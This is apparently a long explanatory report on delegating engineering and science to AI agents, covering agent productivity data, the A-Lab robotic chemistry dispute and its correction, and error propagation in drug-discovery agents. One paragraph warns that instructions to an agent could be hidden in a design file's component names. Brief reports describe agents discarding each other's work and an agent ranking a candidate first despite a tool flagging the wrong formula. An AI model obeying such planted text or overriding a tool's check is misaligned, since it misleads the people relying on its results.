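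Göpfert and colleagues also want narrow tasks with clearly defined objectives. The limit on cycles per instruction is good evidence for this, but the bracket shows that a part can meet a precise objective and still be wrong if the objective leaves out a load. The researchers recognise this problem and ask engineers to consider a design's wider context as well. They give the example of a rain jacket whose coating would pass any test of water resistance but contains toxic "forever chemicals".

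Göpfert and colleagues ask for designs that the responsible people can understand. Sumner achieved this by keeping the Rust code close to the Zig code. A thorough redesign might have produced better Rust, but his team would have found it much harder to check. Göpfert and colleagues also recommend restricting what agents can access. The Bun agents that discarded each other's work are a mild example of the problems that can occur without such restrictions.

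The hardest risk to guard against is that people check less as errors become rarer. Bun's 19 known regressions are about one per 53,000 new lines. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would take more than 100 hours, on average, to reach one, and few people stay alert for that long. Accountability, which Göpfert and colleagues propose as a way to keep people checking, won't by itself help anyone notice a fault that rare. It makes more sense for reviewers to focus on the code where tests are weakest, such as placeholders and unsafe blocks.

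Another warning is that someone could hide instructions to an agent in a design file, for instance in the name of a component. None of these projects tested for this, so a company that lets agents read its suppliers' drawings would need to do so itself.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Tests let agents produce code quickly, but a company earns nothing until it releases a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures the difference between coding activity and releases. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of changes), rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% once interactive agents were added, and 180% with autonomous agents as well.

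The gains shrank closer to the finished product. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% increase in coding led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, so each release took more than twice as many commits as before. IT Brew reports a wider gap for agents that work alongside a developer, with 741% more lines of code but 20% more releases. The study also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

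Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard economic formula with this elasticity, and with equal weights for illustration, output is

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the AI's contribution and *H* the human one, both starting at 1. Raising *A* to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output by only 24%. Even an unlimited *A* would raise it by no more than 26%.

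Commits and releases are both rough measures. Agents may commit more often than people do, and a single release can be very large. Bun 1.4 counts as one release, although it contains the whole port and fixes more than 2,900 issues. Its schedule still fits the general pattern. The agents wrote the port and got it to pass the tests in 11 days, while the stable release came 98 days after the merge. During those 98 days, the team also fixed regressions and added features.

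In the formula, additional human time increases output much more than additional code does. If *A* is already 2.8, raising the human contribution by 20% increases the total gain in output from 24% to 47%. A company whose agents already write code faster than the company can release it would probably gain more from better tests and more time for reviewers than from more agents.

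## Robotic laboratories: the A-Lab and its successors

An agent can test the design of a processor or a bracket many times in simulation. In chemistry, testing usually means running an experiment, which uses up material, and then identifying what it produced. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California is the best-known attempt to automate both steps. Its robots make inorganic powders, and its software identifies them.

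In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists disputed this almost at once. The paper now has a lower count, 36 of 57, and a new title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

The A-Lab's software combined several small, specialised models with a fixed procedure. No language model planned the work, so the software was not an agent in the sense used here. But a laboratory run by agents also has to identify what its robots have made.

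### From a target to a powder

The A-Lab works in a loop:

1. **Choose a target.** People started from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. They looked for compounds that should be stable but were missing from the ICSD, the main catalogue of known inorganic crystals. After further filtering, they picked targets whose ingredients were easy to get.
2. **Propose a recipe.** A model trained on 33,343 published procedures looks for similar compounds and suggests up to five sets of starting powders. A second model suggests a temperature.
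3. **Mix and heat.** One robot weighs and mixes the powders, and another puts them in a furnace, which holds them at full temperature for four hours.
4. **Measure.** A third robot takes the ground product to an X-ray diffractometer for an eight-minute scan.
5. **Identify.** A neural network names the crystals in the powder, and a second program estimates how much of each there is.
6. **Try again.** If the target makes up half of the powder or less, an algorithm proposes another recipe. It stops when a recipe succeeds or none are left.

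The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% of them produced their target.

The A-Lab's search for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, shows the loop at its best. The first four recipes, at 1,100 °C, gave glassy samples with little of the target. At 800 °C they all produced the same two simpler phosphates. Turning those into the target would have released only 8 millielectronvolts of energy per atom, too little to drive the reaction well, so the algorithm tried new combinations of ingredients. One combination formed a different intermediate, which could release 77 millielectronvolts per atom in turning into the target. At 1,000 °C, that combination gave a powder that was 75% target.

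People still loaded the powders and crucibles, cleaned sample holders and fixed the robots. They also made two more compounds by hand, regrinding a failed sample or using a hotter furnace. When the automatic analysis fitted a measurement badly, a person did the analysis instead.

### One pattern, two structures

The atoms in a crystal form layers that repeat at a fixed distance. X-rays reflected from these layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, which appear as peaks in the diffraction pattern. For a repeat distance *d* and wavelength *λ*, the first peak is at an angle 2*θ* from the incoming beam, where

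*λ* = 2*d* sin *θ*

The height of a peak depends on which atoms are in the layers, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. To identify a powder, chemists use Rietveld refinement. They calculate the pattern that a proposed structure would give, then adjust the structure's dimensions and other details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

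A close match does not prove that the structure is right. Magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds made with human help, is an example. In the structure predicted by the Materials Project, the nickel atoms occupy specific sites. Layers of magnesium alternate with layers that are half nickel, and the pattern repeats every 4.2 ångströms. In a disordered version, magnesium and nickel are distributed randomly over the same sites. All the layers are alike on average, so the pattern repeats every 2.1 ångströms.

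At the usual X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, the longer distance gives a peak at 21.1° and the shorter one a peak at 43°. Both crystals produce the 43° peak, but only the ordered one produces the peak at 21.1°, which was missing from the measured pattern. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the sample was a disordered mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides, which chemists have studied for years.

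The extra peak is not always so easy to look for. In a simple row of two alternating kinds of atom with *a* and *b* electrons, its strength relative to the main peak is roughly

((*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*))²

Real crystals are more complicated, but the formula shows how much the choice of metals matters.

| Metals | Electrons | Extra peak, relative to the main one | Target with these metals |
|---|---|---|---|
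| Magnesium and nickel | 12 and 28 | 16% | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Chromium and iron | 24 and 26 | 0.16% | Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ |
| Tin and antimony | 50 and 51 | 0.01% | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |

The ordered and disordered crystals of the tin and antimony compound give almost identical diffraction patterns. The A-Lab reported the ordered one, which would have been new. Leeman and colleagues fitted the same measurement with a disordered compound known since the 1980s, plus some tin oxide.

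Nobody can tell from this pattern alone which version the A-Lab made. Leeman and colleagues prefer the known compound because nothing in the data requires a new one. That is a sensible rule for announcing a discovery, but it doesn't prove that the ordered crystal was absent. A different measurement might settle the question. Chemists have used neutron beams for some other pairs of metals that X-rays can barely distinguish.

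### What the critics found

According to Chemistry World, Robert Palgrave of University College London posted his concerns on social media soon after the paper appeared, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then proposed a fuller analysis. With Leeman and others, they examined all 43 compounds, the 41 from the robot and the two made with human help. The A-Lab's team had classed 36 of these as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the powder. Palgrave, Schoop and their colleagues found four kinds of fault among those 36.

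| Fault | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted order, when a disordered version was already known | 24 of 36 |
| Very poor fit to the measured pattern | 18 of 36 |
| Fitted structure differed from the predicted one | 8 of 36 |
| Compound correctly identified but already known | 3 of 36 |

Some compounds had several faults, and only one had none. That was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the phosphate that the algorithm had found by changing the ingredients.

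A barium compound, Ba₂ZrSnO₆, had the first three faults. The published fit left several large peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could explain all the obvious peaks with two leftover ingredients and two known crystals. Only one of those crystals had the target's composition, and it made up 21% of the powder, far below the A-Lab's threshold.

By their count, the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets as predicted, or 5%. One of these, a garnet, was the other compound that needed a person's help, so the robot made only two on its own. All three had already appeared in the literature between 2021 and 2023, so the A-Lab had made no new materials.

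Part of the problem arose before the robots started, because the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds. The standard calculations can't easily represent two elements sharing one position in a crystal. A crystal that chemists knew only in disordered form could therefore look like an undiscovered, ordered one. Google DeepMind's GNoME, a set of up to 2.2 million predicted crystals, may have the same weakness. Leeman and colleagues noticed similar cases in GNoME but looked at only a small part of the set.

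The refinement program had its own weakness. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on patterns from eight samples of a single compound and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. They rewarded it for reducing the overall mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns. But a small missing peak may barely change the mismatch and still rule out the proposed structure, as the peak at 21.1° did. A chemist who knows which peak the claim depends on will look for it first.

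People made some of the mistakes, not just the software. When an ordered structure fitted the pattern badly and the researchers suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version and still counted the target as made. The paper also passed peer review, but the people who checked the work apparently did not ask, for each compound, whether a known material would explain the pattern just as well.

### The reply and the correction

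Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project with Yan Zeng, replied within weeks. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement on these samples" (XRD is X-ray diffraction). He also offered new evidence that the samples contained the right elements, and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

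The extra evidence is useful but doesn't answer the main objection, because an ordered crystal and its disordered version contain the same elements in the same proportions. The average composition of the whole powder can also look right when the powder is a mixture of other compounds.

The formal correction took more than two years. *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a Japanese book on autonomous discovery, dates it to 19 January 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. This left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. They then reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the result. They confirmed 36 of the 40 and found the other four inconclusive, so the success rate fell from 71% to 63%. (These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues counted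 as full successes.)

The A-Lab researchers also withdrew the claim of novelty. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds for many of the targets. The copy of the paper in the PubMed Central archive still has a one-line summary with the uncorrected claim of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

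The A-Lab team judged 90% of the lab's identifications correct, while the critics judged hardly any correct. Most of this gap comes from how they define success. Szymanski and colleagues accept a partly disordered version of the target, while Leeman and colleagues do not, because disorder can change a material's magnetism, conductivity or performance as a catalyst. The critics were right about novelty, but their 5% figure seems too harsh as a measure of whether the robot can make a powder of roughly the intended kind. A company that wants a material for a particular property should still use the stricter test.

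### Handling a sample and knowing what it is

The robots themselves worked well. Over a year and a half, the A-Lab processed 2,455 samples with an average exception rate of 3.9%. Exceptions are faults such as an arm failing to pick up a crucible or the computer failing to fetch a measurement, and 89% of them were mechanical. Broken crucibles caused the loss of about 0.5% of samples, or roughly a dozen.

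These faults are also easy to manage. Szymanski and colleagues designed the system to pause the affected task until a person steps in, while the rest of the laboratory keeps running. Most problems have a written recovery procedure. The exception rate generally fell over time as the team learned what could go wrong.

When the software misidentifies a powder, the system raises no exception, because the robot has weighed, heated and scanned the powder correctly and the software still returns a name and a percentage. This is a silent error, like those in the simulations, so a low exception rate is not evidence that the results are right.

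When software chooses experiments based on earlier results, such an error can also affect later experiments. The A-Lab recorded 88 reactions between pairs of ingredients and used them to skip recipes whose outcome it could predict, which could cut the number of possible recipes for a target by up to 80%. One recorded reaction produces Ba₂ZrSnO₆. If Leeman and colleagues are right that most of that sample was something else, this record could later lead the software to favour a poor recipe. The lab also stops looking for a better recipe once it wrongly counts a target as made.

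The best place for a human check is after the software identifies a compound and before the result is used anywhere, including the reaction database, a paper or a patent application. This need not slow the laboratory much, because the A-Lab measured about 21 samples a day but claimed only two or three new compounds a day, few enough for an expert to examine. The expert should try to fit known compounds, including disordered ones, to the same data, and ask for another kind of measurement if two structures fit equally well. Checking only the claimed compounds would miss targets that the software wrongly reported as absent, so the expert should also examine a random sample of failures.

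According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the A-Lab is also getting a new furnace system that will track reactions as they happen. Researchers now know only what went in and what came out, so this should help them work out why a recipe fails, though someone will still have to interpret the extra data.

### Three laboratories in 2026

Newer projects use language models to plan the experiments, and each has a different way of judging the outcome.

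AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a chemist's request into instructions for a robot that handles liquids. Its developers tested 20 configurations of agents on five experiments, with ten runs each. The robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments, so the evidence from the other three is mainly about the instructions. A robot can still spill a liquid or block a needle while following correct instructions. With only ten runs, a configuration that succeeded every time could still fail about a quarter of the time in the long run.

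OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks avoided much of the A-Lab's difficulty by choosing a measurable goal. Their laboratory optimised its recipes to increase the measured yield of a protein. The intended product was known in advance, so the software mainly had to measure how much there was rather than identify it. This kind of work suits delegation well because each round of experiments corrects the agent's mistakes from the last. People still have to make sure that the measurement responds only to the intended protein. They should also repeat the experiment with the highest yield before relying on it, because the best of many results may be partly luck.

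AutoDNA, reported in November 2026, completed a full cycle of writing and reading DNA in about 200 hours, while people restocked its supplies. A cycle like this can include an excellent automatic check, in which a program compares the sequence that comes out with the one that went in. If they differ, the comparison alone may not show whether the error came from the writing, the handling or the reading. Repeating the cycle would take more than eight days, so it would be worth testing the material at intermediate stages. One completed cycle gives almost no information about how often the system fails.

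### Physical steps that need approval

Most of the A-Lab's recipes failed, but this did little harm because each used a small amount of ordinary powder that was easy to replace. Spending ten minutes approving each of the 353 recipes would have taken a chemist 59 hours, or about three and a half hours a day, mostly to prevent minor mistakes.

The team could let the robots choose recipes freely because people had set limits beforehand. They excluded targets containing radioactive elements, very rare elements such as platinum and gold, or the toxic elements mercury and arsenic. They also left out sulfides and some other classes because of handling concerns, and checked the availability and cost of ingredients by hand. This is a good model for routine work. A person approves a list of ingredients, quantities and temperatures once, and a program that the agent can't change blocks anything outside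 it.

Checking the list of targets is not enough, because a reaction can also produce other substances. While trying to make an oxide of barium, gadolinium, chromium and iron, the A-Lab repeatedly made barium chromate, which contains a carcinogenic form of chromium. Several approved targets also contained lead. A laboratory with trained staff can handle both safely, but whoever approves the work needs to consider the likely by-products, fumes and waste as well as the product. That person should also approve any recipe with a new hazardous reagent before the robot starts.

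A robot should have human approval before it uses a scarce sample, even a harmless one. A common oxide ground up for a scan is easy to replace, but grinding would destroy the only fragment of a meteorite or use up the last of a patient's tissue. The person responsible for the sample should approve how much the robot may take and the order of the tests, starting with those that leave the sample intact. The robot should first run the whole procedure on a worthless substitute, since even a 0.5% chance of a broken crucible is hard to accept when there is no second sample.

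Approval of a costly batch should depend on a second identification of the material. Suppose a robot reports a new coating for the e-bike battery, and a pilot batch costs $50,000. Assume that 10% of such reports are wrong, which is the share the A-Lab's team could not confirm. A $500 measurement that catches four in five of these errors would then save $4,000 on average, so it is worth the money, as is a review before a chip order.

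In a laboratory that makes DNA or proteins, a person should also approve the sequence before synthesis begins. The machine would make a harmful sequence just as it would a harmless one, and checking the product against the order would only confirm that it matched.

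## Drug discovery: a small error carried forward

The A-Lab's researchers could remeasure a disputed powder, but early drug discovery often has no physical sample to test yet. The agent works with a line of text that represents a molecule, and several programs may use that text before a chemist makes the molecule.

*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) opens with a chemistry agent that had to find out whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect, one that affects the liver or bile ducts. *MolDeTox* (2026) lists liver damage, hepatitis and cholestasis (blocked bile flow) among hepatobiliary disorders. The agent made a small mistake and kept going. Mukherjee is concerned about what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision.

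### From a name to a safety answer

An agent can answer such a question in a few steps. It converts the drug's name into a database number or a SMILES string, a text description of the molecule's atoms and bonds. It then searches for recorded side effects. If it finds none, it can look up similar molecules. Edison Scientific's *Molecules* describes an agent that uses ChEMBL, a large public database of drug-like compounds, for both searches.

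The conversion is easy to get wrong without noticing. In SMILES, CCO is ethanol, the alcohol in wine. Dropping the first C gives CO, which is methanol, a poison that can blind people. Both strings are valid, so a program that only checks validity will accept either.

*PRAXIS* (2026) reports identifier errors in 13 of 30 drug records (43%) that a language model produced. With so few records, the true rate could be from about 27% to 61%. A lookup would expose three of the errors, which were two invalid links to papers and a ChEMBL number that doesn't exist. The other ten were more dangerous because a database may accept them. They were wrong ChEMBL numbers, or molecules with a hydrogen atom in a different place or a different arrangement in space.

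Suppose an agent gets the wrong database ID for a drug that damages the liver, and the database returns the record of a different, harmless drug. The agent concludes that the drug has no known side effects, and a second agent ranks the molecule higher because of it. Every program after the first step works correctly, so none gives a warning.

*LProp* (2026) describes why later steps rarely correct an early error. When an agent passes on a result without its uncertainty, the next step may treat a tentative judgement as fact and leave it unchecked. A yes-or-no answer about liver damage leaves out much of this uncertainty. *Integrated Stress Responses and ABCB11 Repression in Drug-Exposed Human Hepatocytes* (2026) uses US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ratings of concern about 953 drugs: 175 are of most concern, 280 of less concern, 238 of no concern and 260 ambiguous. An agent that reported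 every drug without a clear warning as safe would combine the last two groups, and more than half of the resulting 498 drugs would be ambiguous.

Even a negative laboratory result can depend on a threshold. Some drugs harm the liver by blocking a pump that moves bile salts out of liver cells. In one data set from the same study, a drug counts as a non-inhibitor if halving the pump's activity takes a concentration above 100 micromolar. A drug with that label may still affect the pump, so the agent should pass on the threshold with the result.

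The errors can also start in the model's own reasoning. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) examined correct answers for which a model had drafted part of a molecule in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. When researchers corrupted the draft and had the model answer again, 11.5% of one model's answers and 34.6% of another's became wrong. Corrupting the original input did more harm, making 16% to 78% of answers wrong.

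A program can catch many of these errors by looking up the identifier again and comparing the name, formula and spatial arrangement with the original request. But an agent may ignore the result. In one run in *Crucible* (2026), a test of 14 models on chemistry research, a tool reported that an agent's candidate had the wrong molecular formula. The agent still ranked it first as the "most plausible real compound" and put the candidate with the correct formula second. The program should therefore stop the run when the formulas don't match, rather than leave that decision to the agent. *ChemOrch* (2025), which found that one malformed string could spoil a whole chain of reasoning, suggests also returning the agent to the point before the error.

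### What each stage passes on

Finding a new drug takes several stages, and each relies on the results of the one before. *Mozi* (2026), which describes an agent system for this work, names four. The table adds an example of what can go wrong at each.

| Stage | Work | Result passed on | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target identification | Find a protein that affects the disease | One protein | A version of the protein that plays no part in the disease |
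| Hit identification | Search many molecules for some that bind to it | A list of hits | A molecule that binds only in the simulation |
| Hit-to-lead | Test the hits and make variants | A few promising families | Readings from the wrong assay |
| Lead optimisation | Improve strength, absorption and safety together | A candidate drug | Safety data for a different molecule |

The candidate then goes through laboratory and animal safety studies before a company tests it in people.

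*Mozi* treats errors as multiplying from stage to stage, as in the compounding formula. But errors also differ in how much work they ruin. A mistake about one of a thousand possible hits loses only that molecule, while choosing the wrong version of the protein makes all thousand results useless, however accurate the calculations. *Mozi* divides the work into stages, and the results of each must pass a quality check before the next begins. An expert is most useful at the check after target identification, where there is only one decision to examine and all the later work depends on it.

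Agents do make mistakes of this kind. *TxBench-PP* (2026) tests them on preclinical pharmacology, the work before human trials. Its developers read 1,834 failed runs and found that in most of them, the agent had looked at the data and done a plausible analysis but reached the wrong conclusion. Of the scientific errors the reviewers could identify, 71% were errors of method or calibration, such as a cutoff too strict or too permissive for the decision.

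In one task, an agent analyzed data from a CRISPR screen, which uses short "guides" to switch off genes and see which ones cells need to survive. Some guides match several places in the genome, so a researcher has to remove them before the analysis. The agent didn't, and its list of essential genes included many members of related gene families that only appeared to be essential. A company could have spent months looking for drugs against one of them.

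### Prediction tools that change the molecule

A careful agent can still get a wrong answer from its tools. Drug designers use programs such as AlphaFold 3 to predict how a small molecule, or ligand, sits in a protein. Goddard and Croll (2026), writing on a University of California, San Francisco website, show that these programs often predict a different molecule from the one they were given.

Cyclohexane, for example, is a puckered ring of six carbon atoms, but AlphaFold 3 predicted a flat ring. That is the shape of benzene, a carcinogen with half as many hydrogens. The programs also mix up mirror images. Many molecules exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, a property called chirality, and a protein may bind one but not the other. When Goddard and Croll used AlphaFold 3 to predict one form of lactic acid, three of its five predictions had the wrong handedness.

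They then tested each program on 52 antiviral drugs. The table shows how many predictions had the wrong hydrogens or at least one flipped chiral centre.

| Program | Predictions | Wrong hydrogens | Flipped chirality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 52 | 22 | 27 |
| OpenFold 3 (second preview) | 51 | 22 | 16 |
| Boltz 2 | 52 | 16 | 27 |
| Boltz 2 with steering | 50 | 9 | 3 |

Every program except Boltz 2 with steering produced one fault or the other in more than half of the drugs. Steering is an option that pushes the atoms towards valid positions. Goddard and Croll suspect that it comes too late to improve binding predictions, because the program has already placed the molecule in the protein by then.

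The 52 drugs are not independent, since the list includes five forms of the HIV drug darunavir. Goddard and Croll also paired every drug with the same HIV protein, although many of the drugs act on other targets. Their test is therefore a good way to check whether the programs preserve a molecule's chemistry, but it provides little evidence of how often they place a drug correctly in its real target.

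Goddard and Croll cite a February 2026 white paper from Isomorphic Labs, which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind. By their reading, AlphaFold 3's success rate on ligand binding falls from 0.42 to 0.13 when predictions with impossible bonds, wrong chirality or overlapping atoms are removed. That would mean about seven in ten apparent successes were chemically invalid. The rate for Boltz 2 falls only from 0.38 to 0.34, possibly because of steering and generous limits on bond lengths. Isomorphic Labs was presenting its own newer program, which appears to have no such faults, so it had a reason to highlight them in the older ones.

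A program can catch these faults automatically by comparing the hydrogens and chirality of every predicted structure with the original molecule and rejecting any structure that differs. An agent that reads only the binding score would miss these faults.

### SMDD-Bench

*SMDD-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether agents can design drug molecules with tools like these. It gave seven models 502 tasks covering 102 proteins. Every task has at least one known solution. The agents could write code but not search the internet, and each had 8 runs of Boltz 2 and 15 of ADMET-AI, a program that predicts properties such as absorption and toxicity.

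The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, solved 40.2% of the tasks. Nearly all of its successes came from lead optimisation, where it had to improve some properties of a molecule while keeping others the same. It solved about 196 of these 340 tasks but only 6 of the other 162. Most of those 162 require reasoning about shapes in space, for example to join two fragments so that both stay in place in the protein. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 9 of the 162 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 7.

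The 58% success rate on lead optimisation may also overstate how well the agents do. Han and colleagues score each molecule with Boltz 2 and ADMET-AI, the same programs the agents use to design it. Submitting the molecule with the best predictions therefore inflates the result, just as choosing a variant by its test score inflates that score. Nobody synthesised the molecules, so the benchmark can't show how many would work.

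Newer models read molecules much better. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems from published drug research. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the available credit and GPT-6.2 Astra 84.5%. Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026) describes a problem that requires assembling a molecule with an 18-atom ring. GPT-6 Astra got it right in all ten attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and produced a 15-atom ring.

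But GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing structures and only about half for choosing compounds and predicting their properties. In one problem, the model had to predict how three related compounds would behave. Later experiments showed that one was stronger against its target, while another crossed cell barriers more easily and lasted longer in the liver. Such trade-offs decide which compound a company makes next, so the lower score is the relevant one for delegating that decision. OpenAI says the results don't show whether its models can discover drugs. The models had one attempt and no tools, and may have seen some of the source papers in training.

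### ChatInvent at AstraZeneca

*Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatInvent, an agent system that the drug company AstraZeneca uses to help design molecules and plan how to make them. A scientist types a request, such as one for molecules similar to the cancer drug Gleevec but less fat-soluble. A supervisor agent divides the request among specialised agents. One generates and scores molecules, another plans their synthesis, a third converts names into SMILES, and an analysis tool filters and plots the results.

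He and colleagues list ten typical errors from the system's development. The supervisor sometimes cut off long SMILES strings when passing them to other agents, the same problem as with methanol but on a larger molecule. The team fixed this by letting some agents read the original request and each other's output instead of the supervisor's summary. Agents also tried to solve chemistry problems from memory, so the team instructed them to use the chemistry tools for every chemistry operation. Some errors disappeared with a newer model, but He and colleagues say that occasional misbehaviour remains.

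Whenever AstraZeneca changes a tool or a prompt, it automatically tests the system with typical questions, such as a request for ibuprofen's SMILES string. These tests catch an agent that calls the wrong tool, but they can't catch a tool that works properly and makes a bad prediction. *From Benchmark to Bench*, a 2026 study of agents on drug projects, similarly separates operational errors, such as timeouts and malformed inputs, from changes to the scientific goals, such as giving solubility more weight after several candidates prove insoluble. An agent could recover from every operational error and still optimise the wrong thing.

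The tools that He and colleagues describe generate molecules, score them and suggest ways of making them, but they don't make the compounds. A chemist can therefore review each proposal before the laboratory spends anything on it, and should check the synthesis as well as the molecule. For *SureRoute* (2026), chemists at the company XtalPi judged the top synthesis route from various systems. The route was chemically unsound for 19% to 27% of targets with leading language models, 14% to 20% with specialised models, and 4.6% with SureRoute. The SureRoute figure comes from the system's own developers, but even an error rate of about one in twenty justifies a short review before ordering chemicals.

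People also kept this decision in a project by OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* quotes Molecule.one's chief executive as saying that humans gave the final go-ahead on experiments and made minor corrections to the procedures.

### A cancer drug proposed by agents

Researchers at Stanford have given agents the widest task so far, from reading old trials to proposing a treatment. According to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*, their agents catalogued about 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week and found that drugs targeting genes active mainly in one cell type, and in an on-off pattern, had been 48% more likely to reach the market. This is a correlation in past data, but companies can test it.

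The agents also proposed a lung cancer drug that would use an antibody to carry a poison to cells with a protein called B7-H3. They had only information from before January 2025. In August 2025 the FDA gave a drug company's treatment of the same kind a special status for promising drugs, and the Stanford team calls this independent validation.

This validation is weaker than it sounds, because companies were already testing such drugs against B7-H3 in lung cancer patients before 2025, and the agents may have rediscovered an idea from their sources. Still, they picked a sensible target out of a great many, which is useful when a person can read the proposal before any laboratory work begins. The team now plans to test other proposals in the laboratory, which should show much more clearly how often the agents are right.

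### The cost of a false "safe" and a false "toxic"

A toxicity prediction can be wrong in two ways. A false "safe" lets a harmful molecule continue, and a false "toxic" ends work on a good one. Let *p* be the probability that the molecule is toxic, *S* the cost of a false "safe" and *T* the cost of a false "toxic". Continuing then costs *p* × *S* on average, and dropping the molecule costs (1 − *p*) × *T*. Dropping it is cheaper when

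*p* > *T* / (*S* + *T*)

Suppose that letting a toxic molecule through an early screen costs the company $2,000, the price of the next laboratory test, which will expose it. Replacing a good molecule rejected by mistake costs $6,000. The same errors cost far more just before a human trial. Reuters Events' *From customer obsession to knowledge obsession* quotes a speaker who puts the cost of a single clinical trial at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose that a failed trial costs $50 million and that replacing a good candidate rejected by mistake costs $10 million.

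| | Early screen | Before a human trial |
|---|---|---|
| False "safe" (*S*) | $2,000 | $50 million |
| False "toxic" (*T*) | $6,000 | $10 million |
| Drop if *p* is above | 75% | 17% |
| Average cost of continuing at *p* = 30% | $600 | $15 million |
| Average cost of dropping at *p* = 30% | $4,200 | $7 million |

A 30% risk is a reason to continue at the early screen but to stop before the trial. An agent that uses one cutoff throughout will make the wrong decision at one of those stages. *TxBench-PP* often found this kind of calibration error.

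The company can also pay for more evidence. Suppose a $200,000 study of liver cells detects 80% of toxic candidates and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the company drops any candidate the study flags, the average cost before the trial falls from $7 million to $3.9 million, including the study.

When an agent wrongly labels a molecule safe at the early screen, the error costs little only because someone tests the molecule again. If the agent's "no known side effect" goes into the candidate's file and someone later skips a liver test because of it, the error costs $50 million instead of $2,000. When the agent wrongly labels a molecule toxic, the company won't find the error unless it also tests a random sample of the molecules it rejects.

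A company's costs can't be the only guide, because the formula leaves out the harm to volunteers. If the candidate might become a very profitable drug, losing it could cost $500 million. The threshold before the trial would then rise to 91%, and the company would save money on average by giving volunteers a drug that is probably toxic.

### Where regulators draw the line

Regulators protect those volunteers by requiring safety evidence before a trial begins. The FDA examines the laboratory and animal data, though it does not need to know how the company found its molecule. This review makes an agent's early mistake less likely to reach the trial, as long as the data come from real experiments on the right molecule.

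FDA issued draft guidance on AI on 6 January 2025. It sets out seven steps for assessing whether a model is credible for its "context of use", the exact question it helps to answer (Singh, 2026, *AI in drug discovery*). FDA wants more evidence when a decision relies more on the model and when a mistake would be more serious. For example, a model that supports a laboratory measurement needs less evidence than one used alone to decide which trial patients can go home without monitoring for a dangerous side effect. In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency set out joint principles for using AI in drug development.

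FDA's draft guidance excludes early discovery and covers only uses that affect regulatory decisions. That seems reasonable, since most molecules at that stage will never reach a patient and later tests can catch a false "safe". But whether the guidance covers a result depends on how the company uses it, not on when an agent produced it. A liver prediction that only helps to rank a thousand molecules is outside the guidance. If the company later cites the same prediction to FDA as evidence of safety, the guidance applies, and someone will need the original identifiers, tool outputs and thresholds to show that the prediction was about the right molecule. A company should therefore keep the execution log from the first screen on.

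## Agents and people as checkers of agents' work

An execution log protects a company only if somebody examines it, and agents fill logs faster than people can read them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe giving swarms of coding agents a short statement of scope and telling them not to stop. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months.

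Another agent could review the work in place of the person at a checkpoint, but only if it let through no more errors than that person would.

### A journal run by agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, describes the broadest test so far. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. The agents wrote 936 studies with code and data, most of them experiments on small open language models, and reviewed each other's work. People chose the topics and paid for the computing, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) notes that the laboratories reported their own level of intervention and that the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

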